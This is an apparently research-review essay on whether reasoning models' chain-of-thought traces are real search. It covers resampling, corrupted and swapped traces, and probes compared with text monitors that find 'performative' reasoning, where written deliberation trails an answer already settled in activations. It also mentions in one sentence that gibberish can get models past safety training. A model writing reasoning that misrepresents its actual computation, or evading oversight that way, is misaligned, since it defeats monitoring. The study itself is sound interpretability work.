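From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the expected accuracy of the rollouts fell steadily. In sentence 13 the model began to convert the number to decimal instead, and accuracy rose sharply. Forced answering missed this turn, since the conversion was still to come. The model then found that the number is 419,430 in decimal and calculated:

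number of bits = log₂(419,430), rounded down, + 1 = 18 + 1 = 19

The model identified the conflict with its earlier result of 20, rechecked the conversion and the final calculation, and explained in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count.

This looks a lot like search, because a conflict between two candidate answers leads to checks that decide between them. To test whether the later sentences drew on the earlier ones, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's access to one sentence at a time and measured how this changed the probabilities of the words that followed. Blocking sentence 12, which introduces the recheck of the 20, had a marked effect on the sentences that state the conflict and resolve it.

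But the turn at sentence 13 may have been partly luck, since the falling accuracy before it suggests that a good outcome was becoming less likely. Resampling shows that the answer depended on the turn, but not that an evaluation caused the model to take it.

The choice of problems also matters, because one sentence can easily change the result when a model solves a problem about half the time, but not when it always solves it. The methods also agreed only loosely. The effects of blocking a sentence correlated with those of resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped the structure of 1,260 traces from five models and found that the causal links between steps did not match the structure of the language, so words like "so" and "therefore" may mislead a reader about which steps led to which.

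### Steps that make no difference

According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found in 2025 that 30% to 60% of the steps in traces from leading open models had minimal causal effect on the answers to standard mathematics questions. Cutting half of the steps barely reduced performance. This is compatible with *Thought Anchors*, because a trace can contain a few decisive sentences and many that have little effect.

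The removable steps may still have been part of a search. A search consists largely of rejected options, such as the failed 8 + 6 line in the Countdown puzzle or the branches about unchosen moves that Chen and colleagues cut from four-in-a-row traces. Deleting these afterwards usually leaves the answer unchanged.

Some search systems delete such branches on purpose. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), a model works through a problem step by step and can issue a command to backtrack. In one setting, the software then cuts the text back to the earlier step, so the model continues with no record of the failed branch. The branch still mattered, because its failure sent the model back. Another setting replaces the branch with a short note on what went wrong.

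Successful checks can be removed for a similar reason. In the base-16 problem, the model rechecked its conversion to decimal and got the same number. Deleting that check would probably leave the answer at 19, but the answer could have changed if the check had found an error. To find out whether a step contributes to a search, an experimenter has to change the step's result.

An answer can also depend heavily on steps that involve no search. In a long multiplication, every line matters, but there are no options to compare. A model that fails when someone deletes "8 × 6 = 48" was using the text to store intermediate results. Showing that it also used the text to compare options requires other evidence.

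### Inserting false steps

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested what models do with bad steps. They altered traces from nine open models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, by inserting a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a Wikipedia paragraph, random characters or the opening of a trace about something else. Each model then continued its own altered trace eight times. They counted the model as having recovered if at least five of the eight answers were right.

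The models nearly always recovered, though less reliably when the change came early, and the smallest model did worst. In one problem, the model had to find a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is put in front of it (64, since 564 = 9 × 64 − 12). The experimenters inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9. The model continued, "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the condition in the problem.

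This appears to be a written evaluation that determines what the model keeps, but a model could also recover by ignoring the false step and solving the problem again. Re-solving would have been fairly easy, since von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, and the question remained in the input. For eight of the nine models, a wrong step lengthened the trace by only 9% to 32% on average.

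*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests the idea that models given corrupted reasoning start the problem again. The experimenters removed the question, leaving only the corrupted trace to work from. Models, especially larger ones, could still reach a correct final answer. They can't have ignored the trace in those cases, but they might still have solved the problem afresh, because traces tend to restate the question.

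Models may be worse at catching their own mistakes than inserted ones. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) describes an initial training run in which early errors typically carried through to the end of incorrect traces. This doesn't show how often models recover, because traces in which the model recovered would usually have ended in a right answer. Still, an inserted error may stand out more than the model's own. In von Recum and colleagues' work, one model wrote "Wait" after a correct step from a different model, then tried an example and accepted the step, so some of the doubt is a reaction to unfamiliar text.

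Phrases of doubt appear to have an effect, whatever triggers them. Normally, about 15% of sentences in the traces expressed doubt. That share jumped after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. When von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after an irrelevant opening, 10% of the way into traces on logic problems, the recovery rate rose by 20.5 percentage points. Adding it after the other changes at that point raised the rate by about 0.6 to 3.2 points.

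They also had another model paraphrase the trace up to a given point, keeping the content. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about 7% and stayed low as the original model continued the trace. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, and seven of the nine models wrote shorter traces. This counts against the view that only the content of the steps matters. The paraphrase may have removed cues that helped the model retrieve an answer, or the habit of checking, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

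### Traces from other questions and other models

If a trace helps only because it is long or because it sounds like reasoning, a trace about a different question should help too. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, using five open models from the Qwen3 and gpt-oss families. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The researchers cut each trace into tenths, gave the model the question with part of the trace, and made it choose an answer immediately. They then replaced the trace with other text of the same length.

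| Text after the question | Change in accuracy compared with no trace, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's own full trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| A trace about another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |

These models' answers therefore depend heavily on both the content and the order of the trace. This would not happen if the trace were only a learned style of writing.

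It is less clear that the steps produced the answer. Accuracy rose fastest in the last 40% of the trace, and by then the text may already state which option is right. A model that has to answer at once can copy that option. Ballon and colleagues do not claim that the trace matches the model's internal computation.

Giving a model only the beginning of a trace reduces this problem. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues at Apple (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B the start of a competition mathematics trace from Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, and let it write the rest. With as little as 20% of the trace, the small model could answer questions that it had previously failed. It also benefited from the rather different traces of GPT-OSS-20B, though the help transferred better within a model family.

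The opening of a trace probably contains the choice of approach more often than the answer, so this agrees with the finding that plans matter. But the retrieval reading predicts it too, since a good opening could make a good continuation more likely without the model comparing options. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) separates several ways a borrowed trace can appear to help. The trace may contain the answer, it may offer partial reasoning for the second model to build on, or the second model may have been able to solve the problem without it.

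The last of these is a serious possibility. Von Recum and colleagues swapped models 30% of the way through altered traces. QwQ-32B, the strongest of the three models, gave mostly right answers on 97.1% of the traces begun by the weakest, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The weakest model did so on 67.1% of the traces begun by QwQ-32B and 65.3% of its own. The stronger model's start hardly helped it, but it had already solved all of these problems once, so it had less to gain than the small model in Bachmann and colleagues' experiment.

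Ballon and colleagues took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave them to another, usually stronger, model. On GPQA Diamond, when the second model was given 80% of such a trace and had to answer immediately, it repeated the wrong answer in 50% to 66% of cases. When it could continue reasoning first, it repeated the wrong answer in 30% to 57% of cases and got the right answer in 26% to 50%, up from 16% to 25%. The extra reasoning therefore improved accuracy, although the earlier mistake still influenced the answer.

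Recovery was less common from long traces than from short ones. This may be partly because the questions that the first model still gets wrong after 80% of its trace are likely to be harder than those it gets wrong after 20%.

### The case against reading traces as reasoning

Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has made the fullest case that the meaning of a trace doesn't matter. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) accept that writing a trace improves accuracy, but dispute that a reader can treat the trace as the reasoning that led to the answer. Their main evidence comes from small models they trained from scratch, because a program can check every step of those models' traces.

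In Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, the task is to find a path through a maze on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. The training traces are records of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of squares it has reached but not yet explored. At each step it explores the square with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the distance travelled from the start and h is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. The record lists each square that the algorithm adds or explores, along with g and h. The traces are therefore genuine searches, in a form that leaves no room for interpretation.

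Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on 500,000 mazes, each with its correct A* search trace and a correct path. They trained a second model on the same mazes and paths, but paired each maze with the trace from a different maze. They then trained both models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths. They did all this for two types of maze.

| Type of maze | Traces in the training data | Correct paths before and after reinforcement learning | Valid traces among the correct paths, before and after |
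|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0%, not reported | No traces |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9%, 89.6% | 97.1%, 98.2% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3%, 99.5% | 0%, 0% |
| Loops allowed | Correct | 56.2%, 89.1% | 81.1%, 43.4% |
| Loops allowed | Swapped | 89.1%, 98.5% | 0%, 0% |

The models trained on swapped traces described searches unrelated to the maze they were given, but still found more paths than the models trained on correct traces. Both did far better than a model trained on paths alone. For the mazes with loops, reinforcement learning made the answers more accurate while the traces became less valid. The reward depends only on the path, so it does not discourage invalid traces.

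In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy dipped and then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They suggest that a consistent pattern in the traces matters more than a correct one.

Kambhampati and colleagues cite similar results for pretrained models. Their group fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions. All the training answers were correct, but the models trained with incorrect intermediate steps did better than those trained with correct steps. Other researchers found that a small model still improved greatly after training on traces full of wrong mathematical operations.

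Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. The dots can't store an intermediate result the way "48" can, because they are all the same. But each dot gives the model another position at which to compute activations, and later positions can use them. The result shows that a model can benefit from extra tokens even when the text doesn't show the useful computation, which is the second of the four readings, not the third.

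Kambhampati and colleagues propose that a trace is best understood as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some text A for which

P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

Training teaches the model to write such an A for each task, but nothing in the inequality requires A to make sense to a person. Strings of gibberish can get a model past its safety training, so meaningless text can change what a model does. Kambhampati also argues in Quanta Magazine that accurately describing its reasoning step by step would be much harder for a language model than guessing the solution.

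They therefore argue that readable traces can create false confidence. In one of their studies, people who saw a trace or a summary of it trusted the answer more, whether or not it was right. They would rather have users or outside programs verify the answer itself.

Kambhampati and colleagues claim less than their opponents sometimes assume. They say that traces may have meaning but do not have to. They exclude commands to outside tools, which those tools must be able to interpret, and they do not object to work on how the tokens help the model, such as *Thought Anchors*.

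### Whether small models speak for large ones

The maze experiments show that a model can write what looks like a search and give the right answer without the answer depending on the content of that search. This refutes the common inference that a right answer following such text must have come from it. The experiments don't establish that large reasoning models work this way.

One difference is that the swapped-trace models were trained to imitate irrelevant text, so they could succeed only by finding the path in some other way, presumably in their activations. Reinforcement learning on a large model doesn't require the model to write irrelevant text. If useful steps lead to right answers more often than useless ones do, training can make the useful steps more common, though it may not.

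Ballon and colleagues' experiment applies more directly to large models. When they gave reasoning models a trace about another question, the benefit disappeared. The two results are compatible because a model trained only on irrelevant traces can learn to work with them, while models with ordinary training come to rely on relevant ones.

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated their comparison using Qwen3 8B, a pretrained model, and found largely consistent results. They again fine-tuned the model on traces they supplied, so the test extends their finding to a larger model but does not show what such a model does with its own traces. They also acknowledge that the model's unknown earlier training makes the results harder to interpret.

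The size of the task may matter as much as the size of the model. The maze models have about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and they do nothing but solve mazes. With enough extra tokens, such a network might well find a path in its activations. It is much harder to believe that a network could work out a proof this way when the proof takes thousands of words and each step uses the results of earlier ones. This difference also weakens Kambhampati's argument about guessing. Guessing may be easier than describing when a single run can produce the answer, but on a hard problem each written step can be easier to produce than the whole answer.

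The measure of validity is also strict, because one illegal step makes an entire maze trace invalid even if the rest is correct. When the share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%, the model may have been making just a few more mistakes per trace while still using most of what it wrote.

Kambhampati and colleagues also argue more generally that DeepSeek-R1's "aha" doesn't mark a change of mind, as a person's would, because a model has no lasting internal state and its next run differs only by the added word. This argument seems too quick. The activations that produce "aha" depend on all the text before it, so a model could write the word because it had detected an error there. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

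The best-known reply, from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, concerns different evidence: Apple's 2025 results on the failure of reasoning models. Speaking to Quanta Magazine, he called those results "wrong" and blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Even if he is right, higher accuracy can't show what a trace contributes, since the models with swapped traces were also accurate.

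Bubeck's stronger point is that an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem in geometry. He says the model produced the solution in its own chain of thought, without a proof-checking program. Nobody had solved the problem before, so the model can't have recalled the answer. Kambhampati accepts the achievement and thinks such models stitch together pieces of reasoning from their training data. But a model that assembles a new proof from such pieces needs some way to determine which ones fit, and that is close to the evaluation that search requires.

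The published text of that solution can't show where the evaluation took place. OpenAI released a summary of the trace that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so outsiders don't have the original steps to delete or alter.

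## Checking whether backtracking marks a change of mind

Deleting or altering a sentence can show whether the answer depends on it, but not what the model would have answered just before it wrote "Wait", or whether that answer then changed. If the likely answer stays the same through every expression of doubt, the doubt may be only a habit of writing. If the answer changes, the timing helps show where the change came from.

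The test has three steps, and few studies carry out all of them. First, researchers find the sentences that announce a change of course, usually with a list of cue words and a language model that judges whether the course really changed. Next, they determine the model's likely answer before and after those sentences, either by making it answer at that point (forced answering) or with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the model's eventual answer from its activations. Finally, they compare the accuracy of traces with and without a change of course.

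In the Countdown trace, an experimenter could force an answer after "22 is too small" and again after "5 − 3 = 2". If the model already gives 8 × 6 / (5 − 3) at the earlier point, it had found the solution before the text changed course. If it gives that answer only at the later point, its likely answer changed along with the text, though this doesn't prove that the text caused the change.

### Accuracy with and without a change of course

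d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, compared accuracy across more than a million traces. They trained three small open models with the group-scoring algorithm that DeepSeek-AI used for R1. Separate copies of the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, practised mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. The two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, practised only mathematics. At regular checkpoints during training, each model attempted every test problem eight times at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is.

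A program searched the traces for cue words, and GPT-4o judged whether the model had dropped one strategy for another. If a trace had no cue words or GPT-4o's verdict was uncertain, the researchers recorded no shift. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

They reserved the term "Aha" moment for a stricter case. For a problem q and a checkpoint k, it has three conditions:

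P_i(correct on q) < δ₁ at every earlier checkpoint i

P_i(shift on q) < δ₂ at every earlier checkpoint i

P_k(correct on q, given a shift) − P_k(correct on q) > δ₃

The three conditions are that the model has mostly failed the problem until now, has rarely changed course on it, and now succeeds more often in traces with a shift than in its traces overall. Each condition has a threshold δ that sets how strict it is.

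Shifts of any kind appeared in 6.31% of traces, and the strict detector flagged only 1.79%. However, the strict definition describes an ability that appears suddenly in training, rather than search. A model that had backtracked usefully from the start would fail the second condition, so we can infer little about how often models search from the rarity of "Aha" moments.

The broader count of shifts is more relevant. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time and traces without one 16.44%. That gap looks damning, but it comes mostly from pooling three very different tasks:

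| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.51% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
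| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 4.96% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

About five in six of the small model's shifts occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. Even if shifts had made no difference to accuracy within any task, this uneven distribution across tasks would have produced an accuracy of about 5% with a shift and 16% without.

The mathematics results are stronger evidence, because traces with a shift were less accurate for every model. Part of this gap comes from which problems prompt a shift. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gap shrank from 18.4 percentage points to 8.3 when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces on the same problem. On crosswords, traces with a shift were more accurate, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in the same kind of comparison.

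The figures for R1 need particular caution because the paper gives R1's shift rate as 0.00% to 0.25% in the text but 4.96% in the table. R1's accuracy is also suspiciously low. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy above 95% for the best models on the same benchmark, MATH-500, so the prompt, the length limit or the scoring probably lowered R1's score.

The models that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained themselves may not have learned much about backtracking. Training raised their accuracy by only 4 to 8 points on mathematics and from 0.00% to 0.01% on Rush Hour. R1-Zero, by comparison, gained more than 60 points on the AIME. The results therefore apply better to small models early in this kind of training than to a mature reasoning model.

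### Why a lower score doesn't make backtracking useless

Backtracking makes most sense after a model has made an error. Suppose a model writes 100 traces and makes an early error in 40 of them. In 20 of those 40, it detects the error and backtracks, and it reaches the right answer in 8. The other 60 traces are right from the start. Traces with backtracking are then right 40% of the time (8 of 20), and traces without it 75% of the time (60 of 80). This comparison makes backtracking look harmful, even though it raised overall accuracy from 60% to 68%.

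Comparing traces on the same problem only partly solves this, because one attempt may contain an error that another doesn't. A fair comparison would start from the same faulty text and have the model either backtrack or carry on. Bogdan and colleagues came close to this with resampling, and found that backtracking sentences had a large effect on the answer.

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, found the same pattern of failure. At the start of a paragraph, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave "Wait" an average probability of 25.75% in traces that ended in a wrong answer and 15.40% in traces that ended in a right one. The researchers then suppressed the words most typical of wrong traces, including "Wait", "Alternatively" and "But". Accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B, which suggests that these words were not harming the models.

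The suppressed words also included "In" and "If", so some of the loss may not come from backtracking. A third model, s1.1-32B, which had learned to reason from only about 1,000 example traces, did slightly better without such words (71.2%, up from 70.2%). It used "Wait" more often than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B before reaching a right answer, but a sharp rise in the answer's probability followed it far less often. The same word may therefore be much less useful in some models than in others.

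d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tried to trigger reconsideration from outside. After a model had answered, they ran it again with the same settings and an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500 the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 points. In all, 50,574 answers went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. Simply running the model twice should produce about as many losses as gains, so the cue or the additional text must have helped.

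The paper's summary links this gain to high uncertainty. In fact, the 8.41 points cover all the mathematics traces, and the gain was larger in the most uncertain fifth. The researchers measured uncertainty by the entropy of each next token:

H = −(the sum, over all possible tokens, of p × ln p)

H is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The model's own shifts did not help even when uncertainty was high. On mathematics, traces with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate than others in the most uncertain fifth, and 22.9 points less accurate in the rest. The triggered version worked better, but it was a complete second pass that the model did not start itself. This result shows that reconsidering can help a model, but it doesn't show that a model reconsiders at the right times on its own.

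### Reading the answer while the model writes

Accuracy at the end of a trace can't show what happened inside it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracked the likely answer through the traces of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, and GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

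They read the answer in three ways at each point in the trace:

- A probe predicted the model's final answer from its activations so far. It learned which tokens to give most weight, because the answer is not readable at every token.
- Forced answering ended the reasoning and made the model choose A, B, C or D.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and named the answer that the model seemed to be heading for. Its instructions were not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

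If the probe knows the answer long before the monitor does, the model is writing as though it were still deciding. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. They measured it by how differently the two accuracies rise over the trace:

performativity rate = the average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy climbs steadily from 85% to 95% over a trace while the monitor's climbs from 25% to 95%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.70, and the rate is the difference between them, 0.60. Most of the text then only reveals what the activations already contained. A rate near zero means the two accuracies rise together.

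| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easy recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, easy recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, hard science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very large for R1. On hard questions, its likely answer improved at about the same pace as the written reasoning progressed, as one would expect if the model were using the written steps to reach its answer. GPT-OSS shows the same tendency, but much of its reasoning on hard questions still looks performative.

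These rates depend partly on the method. The cautious monitor outputs "N/A" early in a trace, which lowers its accuracy there and widens the gap. The researchers also trained the probe only on the easier questions, so it could have missed answers already present on the harder ones. But forced answering, which needs no such training, gives similar results.

In one of the paper's examples, R1 was asked what people meant by "New World Order". It wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed above 90% from the beginning. Another question asked what a print command would output in Python 3. The probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that fitted Python 2. At step 38 the trace turned to the difference between the two versions, and both the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed.

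The Python case also shows a problem with the word "performative". An answer that the probe predicts with confidence is the model's leading answer at that point, and later text can still overturn it. A reader who had stopped at 90% would have wrongly concluded that R1 had settled on an answer and that the rest was for show. Such reversals were uncommon on easy questions. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy.

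### Whether doubt and change coincide

Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark each point where the text backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a realization. In 215 of R1's 522 traces on easy questions, the probe's confidence in its answer stayed at or above 90% throughout. These traces contained 0.020 marked points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096.

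Expressions of doubt were therefore about twice as common when the model's likely answer was uncertain at some point. According to the paper's summary, they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but these figures don't support so strong a claim. Even R1's most confident traces had a marked point about once every 50 steps. A "Wait" is some evidence of real uncertainty, but no single one is reliable.

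The results on timing are weaker still. The researchers defined a shift in belief as a change of 20% in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next, and checked whether a marked sentence appeared within ten steps. On easy questions, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift as it did otherwise, which suggests that the activations changed and the text followed. On hard questions the pattern disappeared. For GPT-OSS, the marked sentences tended to come before the shifts, as if writing the doubt helped cause the change. The trends also changed substantially when the researchers chose a different window or threshold.

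Detecting an error and writing "Wait" may not happen in a fixed order. A model may detect an error internally, in its activations, and then write "Wait", or it may write "Wait" out of habit and find an error because it went back to check. The word would be useful in both cases, but only in the first would it mark a change of mind that had already happened.

### After the answer has settled

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answering after every sentence to find the point at which the answer becomes stable. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. If p_i is the model's confidence in the answer it gives after sentence i, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

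boundary = the i for which p_i − p_(i−1) is largest

Every trace has a largest rise, so the useful measure is how sharp that rise is. In gpt-oss-20b, it was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence usually took the model from no firm answer to its final one. The largest rise came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in gemma's traces, depending on the benchmark, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b's.

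Before the boundary, the models often favored an answer that they later dropped. Traces of gpt-oss-20b that contained such provisional answers were more than twice as long as those without them. Separate attempts at the same MATH-500 problem also tended to produce the same provisional answers, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. These answers look like real candidates that arise from the problem, which fits search well, although the measurements don't show why the model dropped them.

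After the boundary, the text still hedged and rechecked, but the answer hardly changed. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in the answers that models write down. They marked every candidate answer in the mathematics traces of eight reasoning models, from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. More than 90% of the passages between one candidate and the next left the answer unchanged, and mostly fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Everything after the first candidate took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, whereas a well-directed search would recheck more on hard ones.

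*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar repetition in three models with 32 billion parameters. In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it did so about five to nine times on average. A word such as "Wait" or "Hmm" followed at least half of all proposals before the last. Most of these words introduced another route to the same answer. But they don't seem to be random, since the researchers could make the models backtrack more or less by adjusting an internal signal of confidence.

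Some of these figures, which make rechecking look wasteful, would be low even for a model that checked well, because a right first answer leaves nothing to correct. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, a gain of 3 points means it has corrected 15% of its errors. Kang and colleagues also count only what follows a complete candidate answer, so they leave out any dead end that the model abandons earlier, like the 8 + 6 line in the Countdown puzzle.

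Forced answering has a similar limitation. It doesn't detect a choice of method until the calculation is done, as in the base-16 problem, so the model may have made the decisive choice well before the boundary.

The text after the boundary also has some effect on the answer. Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems and had it answer again. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, 95% of the answers stayed the same. When they cut the trace at the boundary and altered 20% of the numbers before it, 61% did. When they altered 50% of the numbers instead, the shares were 72% for the later text and 27% for the earlier text. The earlier text matters more, but 28% of answers still changed when half the later numbers were altered. The model must therefore use its later checks, and a different result from one of them could change the answer.

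Some self-checks don't affect the model's answer. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered the numbers leading up to a correct self-check and then forced the model to answer. In one example the model followed the check and recovered the right answer, but in another it ignored a similar-looking and equally correct check and gave a wrong one.

### Why the findings differ

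The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they examine different models, different problems and different kinds of change.

| Study | Models | Traces examined | What counts as a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | Mainly 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, briefly trained | All, including a puzzle the model almost never solved | A new strategy that the text announces |
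| Boppana and colleagues | 120 and 671 billion | Easy recall and hard science | A shift in the probe's prediction |
| Scalena and colleagues | 14 to 26 billion | Only those in which reasoning clearly improved the answer | A different forced answer |
| Kang and colleagues | 7 to 685 billion | Mathematics, after the first candidate answer | A different written answer |
| Cheng and colleagues | 32 billion | Mathematics, science and general knowledge | A different written answer |

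Size and training affect how much backtracking there is to study. The small models that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro studied changed strategy in 1.5% to 5% of their mathematics traces. A typical trace from a mature reasoning model contains several expressions of doubt, but a change of strategy seldom follows every one. A model can also backtrack sensibly and still fail because it lacks the skill to do better on the next attempt, which may have happened on Rush Hour.

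Difficulty matters because a model that can answer a question from memory doesn't need to search, but how difficult a question is depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues ran smaller versions of R1 on the easy questions and found that their answers became readable later in the trace. Reasoning that is performative in a large model can therefore be necessary for a small one answering the same question.

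Boppana and colleagues conclude that performative reasoning depends on question difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues find that model family matters more. Selection probably explains part of this disagreement. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removed exactly the cases that make easy questions look so performative. This left a narrower range of difficulty, which could have made differences between models easier to see.

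### Backtracking without words

All of these studies start from written text. A model could also change its answer while computing a single token, and the text would show no "Wait". This is hard to observe in ordinary models but easier in models with recurrent depth, a technique that uses repeated passes and is reportedly used in OpenAI's Astra. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies Huginn, an open model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn's developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can stop it after any pass and read the answer it would give.

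Cui and Ye gave Huginn 260 multiple-choice questions and recorded which answer it favored after each of 30 passes. They counted a backtrack when one option led for at least three passes in a row, another later led for at least three, and the model ended on the later one. For example, when asked how biologists classify starfish, Huginn first settled on "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

Such reversals occurred in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. In 72% of backtracks, the model abandoned the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, and in 52% the new option was right. The model's preferences also kept shifting for 54% more passes when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When none of the options was right, the probability stayed spread across them.

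This resembles a quick guess that later computation overrules, but it isn't yet proof of search. The model doesn't have to generate candidates, because the question supplies them, and the leading option could change simply because slower associations take more passes to build up. The accuracy figure has the opposite problem from the written traces, because backtracking may be more common on questions the model can get right. The reported backtracks also start only from wrong options. If Cui and Ye left out cases in which the model abandoned a right answer, the benefit of backtracking would look larger than it is.

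Huginn's ability to work without written steps is limited. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for intermediate results in its activations during short arithmetic problems and found little sign of them before the final answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, Huginn scored below 5% without written steps, whether it made 4 passes or 256. With written steps, it scored 24.9% under strict scoring.

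Patterns that look like search can also arise without it. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) examined two other designs, Coconut and CODI, which feed activations back in as input in place of written words. Earlier researchers had seen Coconut spread probability over several routes through a network of linked facts and then narrow it to the right one. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a comparison model that lacked the feedback. Removing Coconut's wordless steps lowered its accuracy on this task only from 98.0% to 97.8%.

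Better evidence comes from an experiment that changes the internal state. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, trained small networks to decide which of two items can be reached from a starting item through a chain of links. The training problems needed three to six links, and the harder tests needed seven to twelve. Networks that fed their activations back as input did best on the longer chains. A network that wrote out its steps did worst, because it tended to choose its first step by how many links an item had rather than where they led. But that network was trained only on the shortest correct chains, which contained no failed attempts or recoveries.

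Cheng and Zhang then made pairs of problems that differed only in two swapped links, which reversed the right answer. At a chosen step, they copied the network's internal state from one problem into the other. This raised the share of answers that followed the copied state by up to 69.9 percentage points on chains of eight links with the swap at the fourth. Swaps near the start of the chain took effect at early steps and deeper ones only later, as expected if the network works outwards from the start. The network is therefore searching in its activations, and this search determines the answer. However, the networks had only four layers, and the pattern was clear only in the version that could not look back at the problem while answering.

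## Finding out what training added

Tests on a finished model don't show where its behaviour came from. If a trained model backtracks usefully, reinforcement learning may have created a new search procedure. It may instead have taught the model when to use abilities it already had, or mainly rewarded a style of writing that happened to accompany correct answers.

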